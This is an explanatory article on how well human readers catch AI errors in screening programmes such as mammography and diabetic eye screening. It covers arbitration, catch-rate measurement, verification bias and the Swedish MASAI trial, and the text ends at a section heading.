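# Human Second Readers in AI-Assisted Medical Screening: How Well People Catch AI Errors

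## Double reading in screening and where AI enters it

Medical screening means testing people who have no symptoms for early signs of disease. When the test produces a picture, such as a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a photograph of the retina or a slide of cells, a trained reader decides whether the person needs further tests. Many programmes have a second reader give another opinion on each picture, because one person working through thousands of mostly normal images will miss some disease and flag many harmless findings. In some programmes, artificial intelligence (AI) now gives one of the two opinions or decides which pictures get a second one. The human readers then also check the AI's work, and which of its errors they can correct depends heavily on the stage at which they read the picture.

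A screening reader has no prior reason to suspect cancer, unlike a doctor who orders a mammogram for a woman with a lump. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) puts the typical prevalence in European programmes that screen every two years at 0.5%, or 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations. In north-east Scotland, where women attend every three years, readers found 8.6 per 1,000 (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*). The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* requires English readers to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At those rates, about 25 to 43 of the 5,000 would show a cancer, or roughly one every week or two.

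### One mammogram through a European programme

When a woman attends the Scottish breast screening service, a radiographer takes two views of each breast. The first reader examines the images and chooses one of four outcomes: return to routine screening because nothing looks abnormal, repeat imaging because the image quality is poor, recall for further tests because she reported symptoms, or recall because the images show a possible cancer. A second reader then judges the same images. The software initially hides the first reader's opinion, but the second reader can choose to see it and who gave it. If the two disagree, an arbiter with at least two years' experience reviews the images and both opinions, then decides.

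Second readers who can see the first reader's opinion may be influenced by it. De Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with a first reader who had more experience than they did, and less often with one who had less. The records did not show who had actually opened the first opinion, so the influence is inferred from patterns of agreement. The finding is still a reason to ask what the human reader knew before judging, in any arrangement that includes AI.

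Arbitration, the step that settles the decision, varies from place to place. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied two London centres in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall, including those that both want to recall. At the Karolinska hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists together discuss any examination that either reader flagged (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*). The programme in Córdoba, Spain, has two readers but no arbitration, and either reader can recall a woman alone, according to *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)*.

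Figures from 22 English centres give an idea of how much arbitration reduces recalls. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, first readers wanted to recall 9.6% of women attending their first screen and second readers 8.9%, but the final decision was to recall only 7.5%. For women who had attended before, the figures were 3.9%, 3.6% and 3.0%.

A recalled woman has more imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* makes core biopsy the expected standard, in which a hollow needle removes a thin cylinder of tissue for a pathologist to examine. Most recalls do not lead to a cancer diagnosis. In the Scottish data, 3,642 of 83,265 examinations led to recall, and 712 of those recalls (about one in five) led to a cancer diagnosis.

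A woman whom the readers clear is not screened again until her next invitation. A breast cancer diagnosed before then, usually because she noticed something, is called an interval cancer. One found at the next screening round is called a next-round cancer, and with hindsight it is sometimes visible on the earlier images. Services may therefore not learn of a miss for two or three years, whereas the assessment clinic identifies a false alarm within weeks. The English guidance calls interval cancers inevitable but expects each service to collect and review them.

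The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading over single reading, based on evidence of moderate certainty. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and decides alone. American readers also recall more women. At three American academic centres in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists reading alone recalled 11.8% of women before they used AI, compared with 4.4% in Scotland, though the American centres used tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography. An expert who advised NICE, the body that assesses health technologies for England, thought American reader studies had very low applicability to Britain for this reason, and because American radiologists read fewer mammograms a year.

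### The accuracy measures

The table below scales the Scottish recall and detection figures to 10,000 women. The number of interval cancers, 24, is an assumption, because de Vries and colleagues did not count interval cancers.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 86 | 354 | 440 |
| Not recalled | 24 | 9,536 | 9,560 |
| Total | 110 | 9,890 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the readers flag, here 86 of 110, or 78%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom they clear, here 9,536 of 9,890, or 96%. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 86 of 440, or about 20%.

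Even with a specificity of 96%, four out of five recalls are false alarms because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. In a clinic where half the patients had cancer, readers with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 96%. Some reader studies use this mix (Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed their radiologists equal numbers of cancers and healthy breasts), so their predictive values do not apply to a screening programme.

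Sensitivity depends on the length of follow-up. Suppose another 60 of the women in the table have a cancer diagnosed at their next screen. If those count as misses, sensitivity falls from 78% to 51%, even though the readings are unchanged. Warren and colleagues counted this way over 39 months and found that ordinary double reading by two people had a sensitivity of 48%. Not all of the remaining cancers were reading errors, since some will have been invisible or absent at the time of screening. Longer follow-up is useful for studying whether AI finds cancers earlier, but the resulting sensitivity is not comparable with that from a study that stopped at a year.

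The last term, the operating point, is the score threshold above which the AI flags an examination. AI systems for mammography typically give each examination a single score, often that of the most suspicious spot on any of the four images. A lower threshold produces fewer AI misses (diseased cases that the AI calls normal) but more AI false alarms (healthy cases that it flags). It also creates more work for people, since a human has to confirm or dismiss each extra flag. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a system that scores from 0 to 100 and set the threshold at 40, because an earlier study had found that this matched the specificity of an average screening radiologist. In the London study, the developer chose a separate threshold for each centre, using 10,000 of that centre's own cases.

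Human readers also have operating points, although nobody sets them explicitly. In the Dutch study *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, 21 radiologists scored their suspicion from −100 to 100 during normal work, which let the researchers work out how a stricter or laxer threshold for recall would have changed the results. The programme recalled 2.33% of women and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000. Different populations and screening intervals explain some of the difference between these figures and the Scottish ones, but readers' willingness to recall probably explains some of it too.

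### Where AI can enter

Most screening programmes that have tried or proposed using AI place it in one of five positions. The positions differ in which AI errors a person still has a chance to catch. The catch rate is how often people catch those errors, and it must be measured separately.

**Replacing one reader** with AI is the arrangement closest to ordinary double reading. A person reads the mammogram without seeing any AI output, the AI reads it separately, and arbitrators settle disagreements. In Warren and colleagues' test, pairs of arbitrators saw the images with the AI's boxes around suspicious areas, the first reader's opinion on paper, and any earlier mammograms of the woman. They did not see the AI's score, and the AI had not analysed the earlier mammograms.

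Arbitrators can cancel an AI false alarm, but they can also mistakenly cancel a correct AI finding. An AI miss is harder to correct because the one human reader has to flag the case unprompted, and the arbitrators then have to side with that reader against the AI. If the reader also sees nothing, the case closes without further review.

Small changes to the reading rules affect which AI errors a person can catch. Some studies in the review by Sossavi and colleagues dropped arbitration and recalled every woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flagged, so women the AI flagged wrongly went straight to the assessment clinic. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) modelled a more cautious rule in the GEMINI evaluation, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Under this rule, the AI replaces the second reader only when it agrees with the first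 that the woman needs no recall, and a second person reads all other cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI read first and a radiologist then reviewed every case, knowing whether the first reader was software or a colleague. The radiologist could catch both false alarms and missed cancers, but the second opinion was no longer independent.

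AI systems also cannot read every examination. The system in the London study could not read examinations of women with implants or examinations that did not have exactly four images. Together with technical repeats, these accounted for 8.7% of women. A programme that replaces one reader with AI still needs two human readers for this group.

**Sorting cases into single or double reading.** The AI scores every examination before anyone reads it, and the score determines how many people read it. MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, used a scale of 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists saw the AI's marks only on examinations scoring 8 or more. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, one radiologist still reads the examination and may catch it, but may well know that the score was low. Two radiologists read the false alarms, knowing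 that the AI scored them high. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues warn that radiologists reading a list enriched with cancers may shift their operating point without noticing.

**Marking images for a reader.** The AI displays a score or highlights spots on the image while the radiologist reads, but its output does not count as a reading. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues showed the highest score for each breast beneath the images and a coloured prompt over any area scoring 10 or more. Because a person judges every examination in full, that person could in principle catch every AI error, whether a mark on harmless tissue or an unmarked cancer. The weakness is automation bias, in which people follow automated advice despite evidence that would have led them to the right answer on their own. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*)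 treat AI as an optional aid that a radiologist may overrule without giving reasons in the report. Radiologists can use that authority to correct an AI error only if they notice it.

When AI serves as a third reader, two people read as usual and the AI can only add cases for discussion. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read without AI results, and any examination with the top risk score went to the consensus meeting, where they could see the AI's output. In GEMINI's live arm, de Vries and colleagues released the AI's opinion and marked regions only after double reading and any arbitration had ended, and only when the AI recommended recall and the readers did not. If the AI misses a cancer, the result is no worse than under ordinary double reading. Reviewers know that the normal process has already cleared the woman, which makes it easy to dismiss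 the AI's alarms, whether false or correct. This design adds work because the AI doesn't replace either human read.

**Clearing cases alone.** The AI reports the lowest-scoring examinations as normal, and no person opens them. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, this removed 20% to 70% of examinations from the reading list. In some designs, the AI also recalls the highest-scoring women by itself. In a Spanish trial summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists did not read low-risk examinations and double-read the rest with AI support. Readers can still correct false alarms in the examinations they read, but nobody checks the cleared group, so a cancer missed there will surface between screening rounds or at the next one.

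This last position has moved from research to the market. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the Berlin company Vara had obtained European clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. In place of a reader, the company monitors the system as a whole. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026), Vara's monitoring software tracks each site's operating point, equipment changes, and detection and recall rates, and can return a site to full human reading if these move outside preset limits. This monitoring may reveal that the AI's performance has drifted, but it cannot identify an individual woman whose cancer the AI has missed.

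A CE mark permits sale but is not a recommendation to buy. The European Commission guidelines, as they stood in July 2026, suggest adding AI support to double reading and suggest against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader. Both suggestions are based on very low-certainty evidence. New Italian guidelines go further on one point by suggesting that AI choose which mammograms get one reader and which get two, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. The Italian guidelines also advise against replacing the second reader with AI.

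### Eye photographs and slides

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and threaten sight before the patient notices anything, so screening programmes regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Trained graders, many of whom are not doctors, place each eye on a severity scale, and the grade determines who goes to an eye clinic. Disease that needs a referral is more common in this screening than cancer is in mammography, typically affecting a few patients in every hundred. Some photographs are too blurred to grade, so the software must be able to reject an image as well as pass or flag it. AI often reads first and sends only the flagged or unreadable eyes to a person, who can correct its false alarms but does not see the cases it missed.

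Pathologists and laboratory staff read slices of tissue or smears of cells, through a microscope or as scans on a screen. Reading a breast biopsy is diagnosis, because somebody already suspected cancer. Reading cervical smears is screening, because most of the women are healthy, and a few abnormal cells may lie among many thousands of normal ones. Software for smears commonly picks out the cells or areas most likely to be abnormal for a person to review. Software that marks mammograms does something similar, but the radiologist still has the whole breast on the screen. Someone who views only the selected areas of a smear never sees the cells that the software passed over, so they can't catch an abnormal cell it missed.

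## Measuring how often a human check catches AI errors

Three separate rates describe how well people use their chance to correct the AI:

- The catch rate for AI misses is the share of diseased cases that the AI called normal but people sent for further tests anyway.
- The catch rate for AI false alarms is the share of healthy cases that the AI flagged but people cleared.
- The rate of mistaken overruling is the share of diseased cases that the AI correctly flagged but people cleared.

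The catch rates for false alarms and misses can differ widely. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, took retinal photographs that three specialists had labelled without seeing any AI output. They then worked out what would have happened if the AI had replaced one of the first two readers and another specialist's label had settled disagreements. For diabetic retinopathy, the blood-vessel damage that diabetic eye screening looks for, the specialists would have corrected 90–97% of the AI's false alarms but only 46–54% of its misses, depending on the pair of specialists. Under this rule, both specialists have to disagree with the AI to correct it. They usually do when the AI flags a healthy eye, because specialists rarely flag healthy eyes, but when the AI misses disease, both have to notice it.

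Even a low rate of mistaken overruling can offset much of the benefit of a second reader. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers caught 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%) and removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%). They dismissed 13 of 316 correct findings (4%), but those 13 lost cancers offset most of the 20 gained. They also raised 55 new false alarms. The counts combine AI and human first readers, so they are not catch rates for AI errors alone, although all 13 dismissals happened when the AI had read first.

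Research on AI advice outside medicine uses other names for the same quantities. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, they responded appropriately in only 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI.

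### A worked example

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 800 have cancer, and AI replaces the second reader. The figures below are invented.

| Cancers | Human flags | Human clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 560 | 120 | 680 |
| AI clears | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 600 | 200 | 800 |

The AI's sensitivity is 85% and the human reader's is 75%. If their errors were independent, the reader would find 75% of the cancers the AI missed, or 90 of 120. In the table, the reader finds only 40 of those, but 560 of the 680 cancers that the AI flagged (82%). Their errors are correlated, so each is more likely than average to miss a cancer that the other missed. Small or faint cancers are hard for both. The correlation also makes it less reassuring when both find no cancer, since they both clear 80 women who have it, while independent readers would both clear 30.

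Correlated errors are common in other work that combines people with AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tend to make similar errors when forecasting, and that prompting the models to think differently did not reliably change this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and humans were right on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements improved accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People may also overlook the correlation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this as "correlation neglect", where people treat the AI's opinion as new evidence even though it rests largely on information they already had.

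The human reading is only the first stage of the check. Arbitrators then settle disagreements between the human and the AI. Suppose the programme recalls all 560 women with cancer whom both flagged, and arbitrators recall half of those flagged only by the AI and 80% of those flagged only by the human. The programme then finds 560 + 60 + 32 = 652 cancers, fewer than the 680 the AI flagged. The catch rate for AI misses falls from 33% after the first reading to 27% after arbitration (32 of 120). The rate of mistaken overruling is 9% (60 of the 680 cancers the AI flagged).

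Neither rate can be calculated from the total of 652. A second programme with the same AI could also find 652 cancers with a catch rate of zero, if its readers caught none of the AI's misses and its arbitrators cancelled 28 correct findings. The catch rate can even fall while the total rises. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to overseeing AI in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. With the AI assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

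### When the check finds more cancers than the AI alone

The next table changes the assumptions. In every row, arbitrators keep 80% of the human-only cancers.

| Assumptions | Both flag | AI only | Human only | Found after arbitration | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 560 | 120 | 40 | 652 | 680 |
| Arbitrators keep 80% of AI-only cancers | 560 | 120 | 40 | 688 | 680 |
| Independent errors | 510 | 170 | 90 | 667 | 680 |
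| Independent errors, arbitrators keep 80% of AI-only cancers | 510 | 170 | 90 | 718 | 680 |
| Weaker AI, with 70% sensitivity | 480 | 80 | 120 | 616 | 560 |

Even if the human reader and the AI make independent errors, that doesn't make up for arbitrators discarding half of the cancers that only the AI found. In the original example, arbitrators would have to keep more than 88 of those 120 cancers (73%) for the check to find more than the AI alone. The check helps most when the AI is weak, because the human reader then has more misses to catch and arbitrators have fewer correct AI findings to discard. If a programme upgrades its AI, a check that used to increase the number of cancers found could therefore start to reduce it, even if staff work as before.

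Baek and colleagues found that adding human specialists could raise or lower an AI's detection of age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. The AI alone flagged 93% of diseased images. Combined with the two specialists who flagged the fewest images, it found 84%, and with another pair it found 95%. Individual specialists flagged the disease in anywhere from 7.8% to 17.4% of images, so the choice of specialists determined whether the check helped or harmed detection.

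Besides helping to detect cancer, the human check spares healthy women a recall. Of the 99,200 women without cancer in the example, suppose the AI flags 6,000 and the human reader 5,000, with 1,000 flagged by both. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports rates close to these for Google's AI and first readers in five British services. If arbitrators dismiss 80% of the disputed false alarms, 2,800 healthy women are recalled instead of the 6,000 flagged by the AI. The catch rate for AI false alarms is 67%, and the positive predictive value rises from 10% to 19%.

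Compared with acting on every AI flag, this check misses 28 more cancers and avoids 3,200 false alarms, or about 114 false alarms avoided per additional cancer missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a programme weighs missed cancers against false alarms, and on what the AI could achieve alone with a higher threshold. A programme could raise the threshold until the AI alone produced 2,800 false alarms, but the AI would then flag fewer than 680 cancers, perhaps fewer than 652. The fairest test of the human check is to compare it with the AI alone at the same number of recalls.

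### Why routine records overstate the catch rate

A programme could not fill in the tables above from its own records soon after screening, because women who aren't recalled don't get a biopsy and the cancers among them can't yet be counted. This leads to verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test's sensitivity will look too high if only people who test positive get the definitive examination.

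The distortion can be extreme for a human check. In the original example, the programme confirms only the 652 cancers it recalled. The only AI misses among them are the 32 that people caught, so the apparent catch rate is 100% instead of the true 27%. The 60 cancers that only the AI flagged and arbitrators dismissed look like false alarms, so the apparent rate of mistaken overruling is zero.

The same thing happens in published studies. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reported 100% sensitivity for two radiologists and the AI together, because the study counted every woman without further work-up as healthy. The AI missed 13 of the 115 known cancers, and at least one radiologist flagged each of those 13. On average, a radiologist flagged between 8 and 9 of them, but that share is probably too high because the count leaves out cancers that the AI and both radiologists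 missed.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, acknowledges that women whom the AI flagged but radiologists did not recall got no diagnostic work-up, which may have made the AI look less accurate relative to the radiologists. Gaps in follow-up are common. In the review by Sossavi and colleagues, only 7 of 13 studies linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry.

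Sometimes the reference diagnosis comes from the people being tested. Baek and colleagues based theirs on the labels of the three specialists they were testing, and a senior ophthalmologist settled the remaining disagreements. If all three specialists missed disease in an eye that the AI flagged, the study would have recorded an AI false alarm and credited the specialists with correcting it. The researchers, some of whom work for the AI's maker, note that this design may have favoured the human readers.

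In studies of old screening records, there was also no arbitrator who considered the AI's opinion, so researchers have to assume what one would have decided. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used the original second reader's opinion where there had been no arbitration. This rule automatically overruled an AI flag if both original readers had cleared the woman. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* instead simulated arbitrators with the same accuracy as the real ones, but could not account for how AI might change arbitrators' behaviour.

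When a retrospective study assumes how accurately people arbitrate disagreements between radiologist and AI, that assumption can largely determine its result about the human check. Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell examined 108,970 Australian screens, of which 20,120 had a disagreement between radiologist and AI that nobody had arbitrated. They simulated arbitration 1,000 times under different assumptions. If arbitrators recalled every disputed cancer that the existing programme had found, they also had to recall at least 63% of the disputed interval cancers for detection to probably exceed the programme's. If they recalled only 80% of the disputed cancers that the programme had found, they had to recall at least 91% of the disputed interval cancers.

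### Ways to find the errors nobody noticed

**Long follow-up** is the most direct remedy. Researchers link screening records to cancer registries and wait for cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or at the next one, as Warren and colleagues did. In Kelly and colleagues' study, counting those later cancers lowered the AI's sensitivity from 91.3% to 54.1%.

However, if a programme counts every cancer found at follow-up as an AI miss, its catch rate will look too low, since no reader could have caught some of them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers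 and classed 8 as missed and 19 as truly negative, with minimal signs in the rest. A programme should report its catch rate both for all later cancers and for those that reviewers can see on the old images. The second rate is also biased, because reviewers who know that a cancer developed may see signs that a screening reader could not reasonably have acted on.

A service can also use follow-up to audit arbitration. In an abstract from the *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, Williams, Deane and colleagues reported on 829 women whom arbitrators at an English hospital trust had cleared. At the next screen, 11 had a cancer in the same breast. That rate is low, but the audit did not include interval cancers, and none of the disagreements involved AI.

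**Running the AI silently** means having it analyse current patients without showing clinicians its output. This shows how often unaided readers flag cases the AI misses, before it can affect anyone's care. It can also expose technical problems. In *The silent trial*, a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants had done well in development but performed no better than chance on its first silent run. When Kelly and colleagues ran their AI silently on 9,266 screens, it flagged 11–12% of women for recall, compared with 4–5% for the first readers, and they had to change its threshold.

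Running the AI silently does not remove verification bias, because women flagged only by the hidden AI still get no further tests unless researchers add follow-up. It also can't show how readers behave once they see the AI's opinion. Silent trials vary widely in their methods, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) notes that there is no formal guidance for them.

Once the AI is in use, a programme can get some of the missing information by recording each reader's opinion before and after they see the AI's. Researchers can then distinguish readers who never saw the cancer from those who saw it but changed their minds after seeing the AI's opinion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "relative self-reliance" for a measure based on cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Better image display or training might help readers who never saw the cancer,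 while those who changed their minds may need protection from the AI's influence.

Researchers can **plant errors** by showing readers deliberately wrong AI advice on cases with a confirmed diagnosis, then counting how often readers correct it. They know the right answer for every case and can include as many AI misses as they need. But readers may behave differently in a test. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, where half the women had cancer, radiologists flagged 59% of examinations, but only 34% of the same examinations had been flagged in routine screening. A catch rate from such a test set is better for comparing readers or ways of displaying AI output than for predicting how many cancers a programme will miss.

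**Re-examining a sample of cleared cases** can provide an answer sooner than follow-up, but random samples contain few cancers. In the original example, 148 of the roughly 96,500 women the programme did not recall have cancer. A random sample of 5,000 of the women not recalled would include about 8 with cancer, and a second look at the same mammograms would find only some of those cancers. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that statistical corrections perform poorly when a study has few false negatives. It suggests giving the definitive test to a large enough random sample of people who tested negative, though many of them would undergo unnecessary procedures.

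Choosing women with high AI scores finds more cancers per examination. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, people reviewed cases that double reading had cleared but AI had flagged, and they found 24 more cancers. Magnetic resonance imaging can find cancers that mammogram readers cannot see. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, offered it to women with normal mammogram results and AI scores in the top 6.9%, and found cancer in 36 of the 559 women they scanned.

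Samples of this kind can uncover correct AI flags that people ignored, but not cancers the AI missed, because those have low scores. To measure how often each error happens, a programme has to sample low-scoring women as well. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of screening for rheumatic heart disease, used a similar design. All children with a positive screen and a stratified random sample of those with a negative one had a confirmatory heart scan, and the researchers estimated the disease status of the rest statistically.

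### How many screens a catch rate needs

Even with perfect knowledge of who has cancer, AI misses are rare enough to make the catch rate hard to measure. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *L* on either side, the number of cases needed for a 95% confidence interval is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *L*²

Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 AI misses. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* converts cases into people screened by dividing the number of cases by their prevalence. If the AI misses 0.8 cancers per 1,000 screens, 96 misses require about 120,000 screens. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples that to 480,000.

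When an AI's threshold is set so that it misses fewer cancers, a study needs more screens, and so more time, to measure how often people catch those misses. In the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, AI misses ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 per 1,000 screens depending on the threshold. At those rates, it would take 480,000 and 80,000 screens, respectively, to collect 96 misses. In the Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the AI missed 1.8% of screen-detected cancers when it cleared the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, and 18.5% when it flagged only the highest-scoring 3%.

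The catch rate for false alarms is much quicker to measure. At the worked example's rate of 60 false alarms per 1,000 women, a programme would see 96 in 1,600 screens. A manager may have reassuring figures on false alarms within weeks while knowing almost nothing about misses. Small studies of misses also leave a lot of uncertainty. Baek and colleagues' catch rate for diabetic retinopathy is based on 37 AI misses, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

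A service that screens 25,000 women a year would need almost five years to collect 96 AI misses at a rate of 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, plus the follow-up time to discover them. Several services can collect them sooner by pooling their data, provided they use the same AI, threshold and reading rules. Pooling does not help measure an individual reader's catch rate. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter about four AI misses a year, so measuring their catch rate to within 10 points from routine work would take 24 years. Planted errors are therefore the only practical way to test individual readers.

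## Choosing which human reads to replace: the mammography trials

The largest mammography trials involve enough women to measure how often people catch AI misses, but the researchers designed them to test whether a programme can drop some of its human readings without missing more cancers. In Sweden and Denmark, one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms of most women in AI-supported screening. In Korea, where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, researchers added AI without removing the radiologist. Researchers in Britain have just begun to compare two ways of dropping a reader.

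### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a Swedish trial in which AI sorts examinations into single or double reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). They excluded 19 women, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

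In the AI group, only examinations with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists. About 90% of examinations had a single reader, and the total number of readings fell by 44%. The AI's marks appeared only at scores of 8 or higher, so a radiologist who knew this could tell that an unmarked image had scored lower.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. With all the women included, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the ratio as 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without noticeably increasing false alarms.

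Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate alone does not show that women are better off. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. Over two years, the AI group had 82 and the control group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

### Why 12% fewer interval cancers is not a proven reduction

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means it tested whether the new method was worse than the old by more than a margin set in advance. AI-supported reading would pass if the trial could rule out an interval-cancer rate 20% or more above that of double reading.

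The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the 1.20 limit, so AI-supported reading passed, but it would have to be below 1.00 to show a reduction. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

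The press release *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) describes the 12% difference as a reduction. An expert panel more cautiously calls it nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The press release's headline also needs caution. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive, and a simple test on the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.11.

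The margin was a judgement about how much harm was acceptable. Twenty per cent of 1.76 is 0.35, so the researchers would call the new method non-inferior only if they could rule out 35 or more extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. A programme with plenty of radiologists might want a stricter margin than one that cannot staff its double reading.

The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of 355 in the control group (73.8%), a statistically significant difference. But most of this difference comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

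Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random allocation should have put about the same number in each. Some of the gap may be chance, but the control group probably also had many cancers that were still undiagnosed after two years. These may turn up at the next screen, or they may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The expert panel thinks overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the next screening round will test this better.

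### What MASAI leaves unknown about the human check

A radiologist read every examination in the AI group, so the 80.5% measures how radiologists and AI performed together. Calculating a catch rate would also require the AI's score for each of the 420 cancers and what each radiologist decided.

It's also unclear what should count as an AI miss in this design, because a low score reduced the number of readers but did not clear the woman. The nearest equivalent is a cancer that scored below 10 and so depended on a single radiologist. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version that MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, the other 12.9% would have had one reader instead of two, as would 55% of the interval cancers, although many of those may not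 have been visible on the images.

With a newer version of the same software, 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers scored 10, which halved the share that depends on one reader. The share of interval cancers scoring 10 hardly changed. A catch rate measured with one version may therefore not apply after an update, even if the radiologists and the sorting rule stay the same.

The 82 interval cancers in the AI group could also reflect different failures. A lone radiologist may have cleared some women whose examinations the AI had given a low score, and two radiologists may have dismissed cancers that the AI had marked in others. A programme would respond to the first problem by sending more examinations to two readers, and to the second by changing how readers or arbitrators treat the AI's marks. One cannot tell from the total which problem is more common.

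Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in an interview for *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is running the same AI on the control group's examinations. They can then compare how radiologists performed on low-scoring and high-scoring examinations with and without AI support. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect.

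This comparison will be useful, but it cannot show whether worse results on low-scoring examinations in the AI group were caused by the missing reader, the influence of the AI, or both. In the control group, two radiologists read each of these examinations without knowing its score. In the AI group, one radiologist read each examination with AI support. Separating the two causes would require a third group, in which one radiologist read without AI.

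The trial's setting also limits how far any catch rate would generalise. All the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

### Denmark, Korea and an older British trial

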